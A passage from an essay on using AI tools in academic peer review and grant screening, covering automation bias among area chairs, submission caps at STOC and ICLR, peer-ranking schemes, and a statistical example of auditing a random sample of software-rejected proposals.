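| Desk-reject support | Flag papers that may be incomplete, out of scope or in breach of the rules | Chairs check each flagged paper and decide |
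| Rubric report (not used) | Rate originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity | An associate chair reads the paper with the report, and two more senior people confirm any rejection |

CHI decided not to use the rubric report in its 2027 review. Two days before Cox and colleagues published their post, the researcher Echtler (2026) publicly asked the organisers to release the rubric and name the language model behind it, though the timing may be a coincidence.

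Papers that the rubric report rated well would have gone to full review, so a mistake in their favour would only have taken up reviewers' time, and three people would have had to agree to each rejection. But the associate chair would have read the report alongside the paper, before forming their own view. If the other two had started from the same report, their agreement would have been weaker evidence than it seemed. The report would also have been the only one of the four tools to rate importance, which can't be reliably judged at the time of review.

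Matching reviewers to papers may influence results more than its administrative character suggests. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS twice sent a sample of papers to two independent committees, and both times the second rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Much therefore depends on who reviews a paper. An associate chair at CHI has "full authority" over that choice, but she handles about 15 papers and gets three suggested reviewers for each, so the easy option is to accept the suggestions.

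People given the same authority can use it differently. For *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people who had served as area chairs for machine-learning conferences. About half took an active part, reading papers and arguing for ideas they found promising. Others were reluctant to read the papers and acted more like judges, deciding from the reviewers' arguments. Five worried whether it was proper to overrule reviewers at all. Some reported spending about 10 minutes on a paper and others several hours.

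A chair who spends 10 minutes on each of 15 papers finishes in two and a half hours, while another chair with the same number may take perhaps a full week. Both have final authority, or something close to it, over their papers. But the chair who spends 10 minutes on a paper can do little more than read the reviews, so if software summarises them, she may rely on it for nearly everything. At ICML, 47% of the area chairs who answered a survey had used a language model in their work, and combining the reviewers' views was among the most common uses. ICML had given them no specific guidance.

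The interviews took place in 2023 with volunteers from one field, so the proportions may be different now. The range still suggests that an institution that relies on a chair as its safeguard should specify her work, for example by requiring her to read any paper she rejects against the reviewers' advice. It should also give her few enough papers to do this.

### First impressions, warnings and appeals

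Arous and colleagues suggest withholding AI-generated material from chairs until they have formed an initial judgement. They cite research by Fogliato and colleagues in which doing this led people to engage more actively. The rule addresses the risk that a recommendation will replace the evaluator's own reasons. It adds little work if the evaluator was going to read the whole file anyway, but a great deal if the recommendation was supposed to save them from reading it.

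When panel members record a grade before seeing the software's score, the funder can also see how much they change it afterwards. If a panel member gives a proposal 5, sees that the software gave it 8, and raises her grade to 7, the record shows the two-point change. An agreement rate can't show this. She may still be too ready to change her mind, but the funder can ask her why she did.

One of the area chairs wanted the opposite order, with automated judgements shown as early as possible so that more people could check them. Each view suits a different kind of advice. If software reports that a table contradicts the text, reviewers should hear about it early, because they can check the table. A rating gives them nothing to check, so they should see it late or not at all.

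Advice could also come with a statement of when to distrust it. The AAAI-26 reviews might have carried a warning about equations and tables. The funder's software could flag any proposal that combines fields that rarely appear together in its data, and leave that proposal unranked. The evidence for such warnings is thin, since the parole experiment described earlier used simulated advice and explanations. Warnings can also fail through overuse, because a supplier who fears blame will attach one to everything and panel members will stop reading them. They also cannot cover faults that nobody has discovered.

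Appeals can catch errors that only the applicant is likely to spot, such as a misread budget. The person who hears the appeal must be able to reverse the result, and the applicant must know that software ranked her proposal and what information it used. The law may require the funder to offer some applicants this kind of appeal. If a tenth of its 380 rejected applicants appealed and each case took half an hour, the appeals would take 19 hours. That is manageable if the funder hears them before the panel meets and limits them to mistakes of fact. But if a model rated a proposal poorly for resembling past failures, the applicant can't easily appeal, because there may be no factual mistake to correct.

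### Separating criticism from the power to decide

A reviewer at most conferences writes a critique and also gives the score that follows from it. Wang and colleagues, who want to limit the influence of any single unchecked judgement, make four proposals:

1. Whoever writes a critique should not also turn it into a score or recommendation.
2. Somebody else should check an influential judgement before it counts, asking whether it is clear, supported by evidence and based on a correct reading of the paper. This is a check on the review and not a second full review.
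3. Authors and others should be able to challenge a judgement, and the institution should be able to revise or remove it.
4. If a judgement influenced a decision and later proves to be poorly supported, the record should show both the judgement and its correction.

The fourth proposal takes little effort and is probably underrated. Few reviewers learn that they were wrong, and an institution that keeps no record of errors can't tell which reviewers or software repeatedly produce unsupported claims.

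Wang and colleagues also describe one way to carry out the proposals, using two tracks. In the first, AI writes a critique without a score, and people record where they agree, where they disagree and what is missing before they reach their own judgement. In the second, people write the critiques, and AI works out which rating fits each one and checks the support for it. A chair sees the results of both tracks and decides.

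The first track has the order wrong if the aim is independent judgement, because the human supervisor starts from the machine's list of points. A similar problem arose in a small trial with one borderline paper, four supervisors and an area chair. All four supervisors found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, but only two of them consulted the manuscript. The other two may have been able to judge whether the critique was sensible, but they could hardly tell whether it was true or what it had left out.

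The second track gets the order right but has a different drawback. If a reviewer lists five faults and considers all of them trivial, software that reads her list may still give the paper a low rating, which the chair then sees. The rating is meant to expose reviewers whose scores don't match their reasons, but it might also override a sound judgement that a reviewer failed to put into words. Wang and colleagues tried the procedure on only one paper, which can show only that it can work in practice, and they claim no more than that.

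### Fewer papers, or less reading of each

These procedures need people with time to read, so some institutions have tried to reduce the amount of material. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for its 2027 edition, makes submissions public under their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says the rules were introduced because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

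The limit has not kept the total number of submissions down, if that was its purpose. STOC's two previous editions each drew about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 its public list for 2027 showed 1,665. The number might have been higher without the limit.

The videos apply a kind of tracing to authors by testing whether at least one person understands the paper and will answer for it. They take time to make and watch, and may give a fluent speaker an advantage over a better mathematician. Names on submissions bring back the risk that reviewers will favour famous authors.

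Arbuzov and colleagues doubt that submission limits help much. They simulated several, using a model of peer review fitted to the two NeurIPS experiments. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, has set a cap of 20 papers per author for 2027, which would have affected fewer than 0.2% of its authors in the previous round. A stricter limit of two papers per lead author would save 24% of reviewing hours but keep out about 6% of the best papers. ICLR also restricts authors who have never published at a major venue. In the simulation, this saves only about 4% of the hours, and newcomers lead 76% of the papers it blocks, although they make up 29% of authors. The model counts a paper as good if reviewers tend to agree that it is, so the simulation can't show whether a limit would keep out work that reviewers fail to appreciate.

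One proposal for peer review asks people to read less of each paper at first. Each submission supplies a reader, who ranks short summaries of ten papers, and only the top-ranked papers receive full reviews. The ALMA observatory already has applicants for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. In a simulation, the new process takes a little over half the hours that review takes now and selects papers better, though authors whose papers are eliminated early get no written review. The design includes an AI check that rejects a fifth of papers before the ranking, but the process also works without it. Dropping the check adds about 24 minutes of reading per submission, a modest amount given that a person then looks at every paper, even if only in summary.

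The imaginary funder could copy this. If each of its 400 applicants spent an hour sorting ten summaries, every proposal would get ten human readings, and the panel could take the 20 with the best average positions. Because applicants would be judging their rivals, some might mark down a strong competitor. Assigning the summaries at random reduces the incentive to do this, since each applicant affects only ten of the 400 proposals. The summaries would also need care because AI would draft them under the design that Arbuzov and colleagues propose, although authors would correct and approve them.

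Hiring committees can reduce the incentive to write many papers by limiting how many they consider. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty has asked committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A candidate would gain little from a fourth paper, and the committee might read the three. But with 100 candidates there would still be up to 300 recent papers to read, so a person or software would probably choose a shortlist first.

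### Auditing a tenth of the rejections

Suppose the funder keeps its software because it can't find enough readers for 400 proposals, but wants to check what the software rejects. It draws 38 of the 380 rejected proposals at random and mixes them with the 20 finalists. The panel receives all 58 in random order, without ranks or scores, and isn't told which ones the software rejected. Members grade each proposal before they see the software's assessment of it. Any of the 38 that the panel rates highly enough competes for a grant in the same round.

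Keeping the source of each proposal secret avoids the prejudice that reviewers at "la Caixa" worried about. It adds no work for the funder, because its panel reads every proposal properly anyway.

With 100 hours available, the panel could spend an hour on each of the 58 proposals and have 42 hours left for a closer look at the strongest. If two audited proposals joined the 20 finalists, each of the 22 would get nearly two more hours. The finalists would then receive about three hours of attention each instead of five, which would disadvantage the applicants whom the software favoured.

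Suppose the software has rejected 20 proposals that the panel would have wanted among the finalists. An audit of a random tenth of the rejections should find 2 of them on average, but about 11% of the time it will find none.

The audit also lets the funder estimate its error rate. If the panel finds 2 wrongful rejections among 38, the rate is about 5%, which suggests 20 among all 380. This estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 65. Even an audit that found no wrongful rejections would be compatible with as many as 33. Combining several rounds would give a better estimate. If the funder found 10 in 190 over five years, and neither the software nor the applications had changed much, the interval would narrow to roughly 10 to 36 a year.

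If the funder used the same 38 readings on the proposals ranked 21 to 58, it would probably rescue more proposals, because near misses should be common there. But it would learn nothing about the proposals at the bottom, where a model trained on past scores may have ranked the most unusual ideas. A random sample gives every rejected applicant the same 1 in 10 chance of a human reading. It also gives the funder new grades for the kinds of proposal its model scores poorly, which it can use to retrain the model.

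A funder that uses software to make its shortlist should decide before an audit what result would make it stop. It might announce, for example, that people will make the shortlist next year if the audit finds more than 4 wrongful rejections. Otherwise the director who bought the software will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

The audit does very little for applicants. It leaves 342 proposals unread, and on average 18 of the 20 wrongly rejected ones stay rejected. Fewer applicants lose a grant this way than lose a place among the finalists. If each of the panel's ten favourites has a 95% chance of passing the software's screening, the funder loses one every two years on average. Auditing a tenth of the rejected proposals would recover one every 20 years.

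An audit also cannot find a mistake that the panel would make too. At "la Caixa", for example, reviewers and software both misjudged an eventual winner. If the funder's panel and its model are both biased towards conventional work, the panel will give a low grade to an original proposal that the model rejected, and record the rejection as correct.
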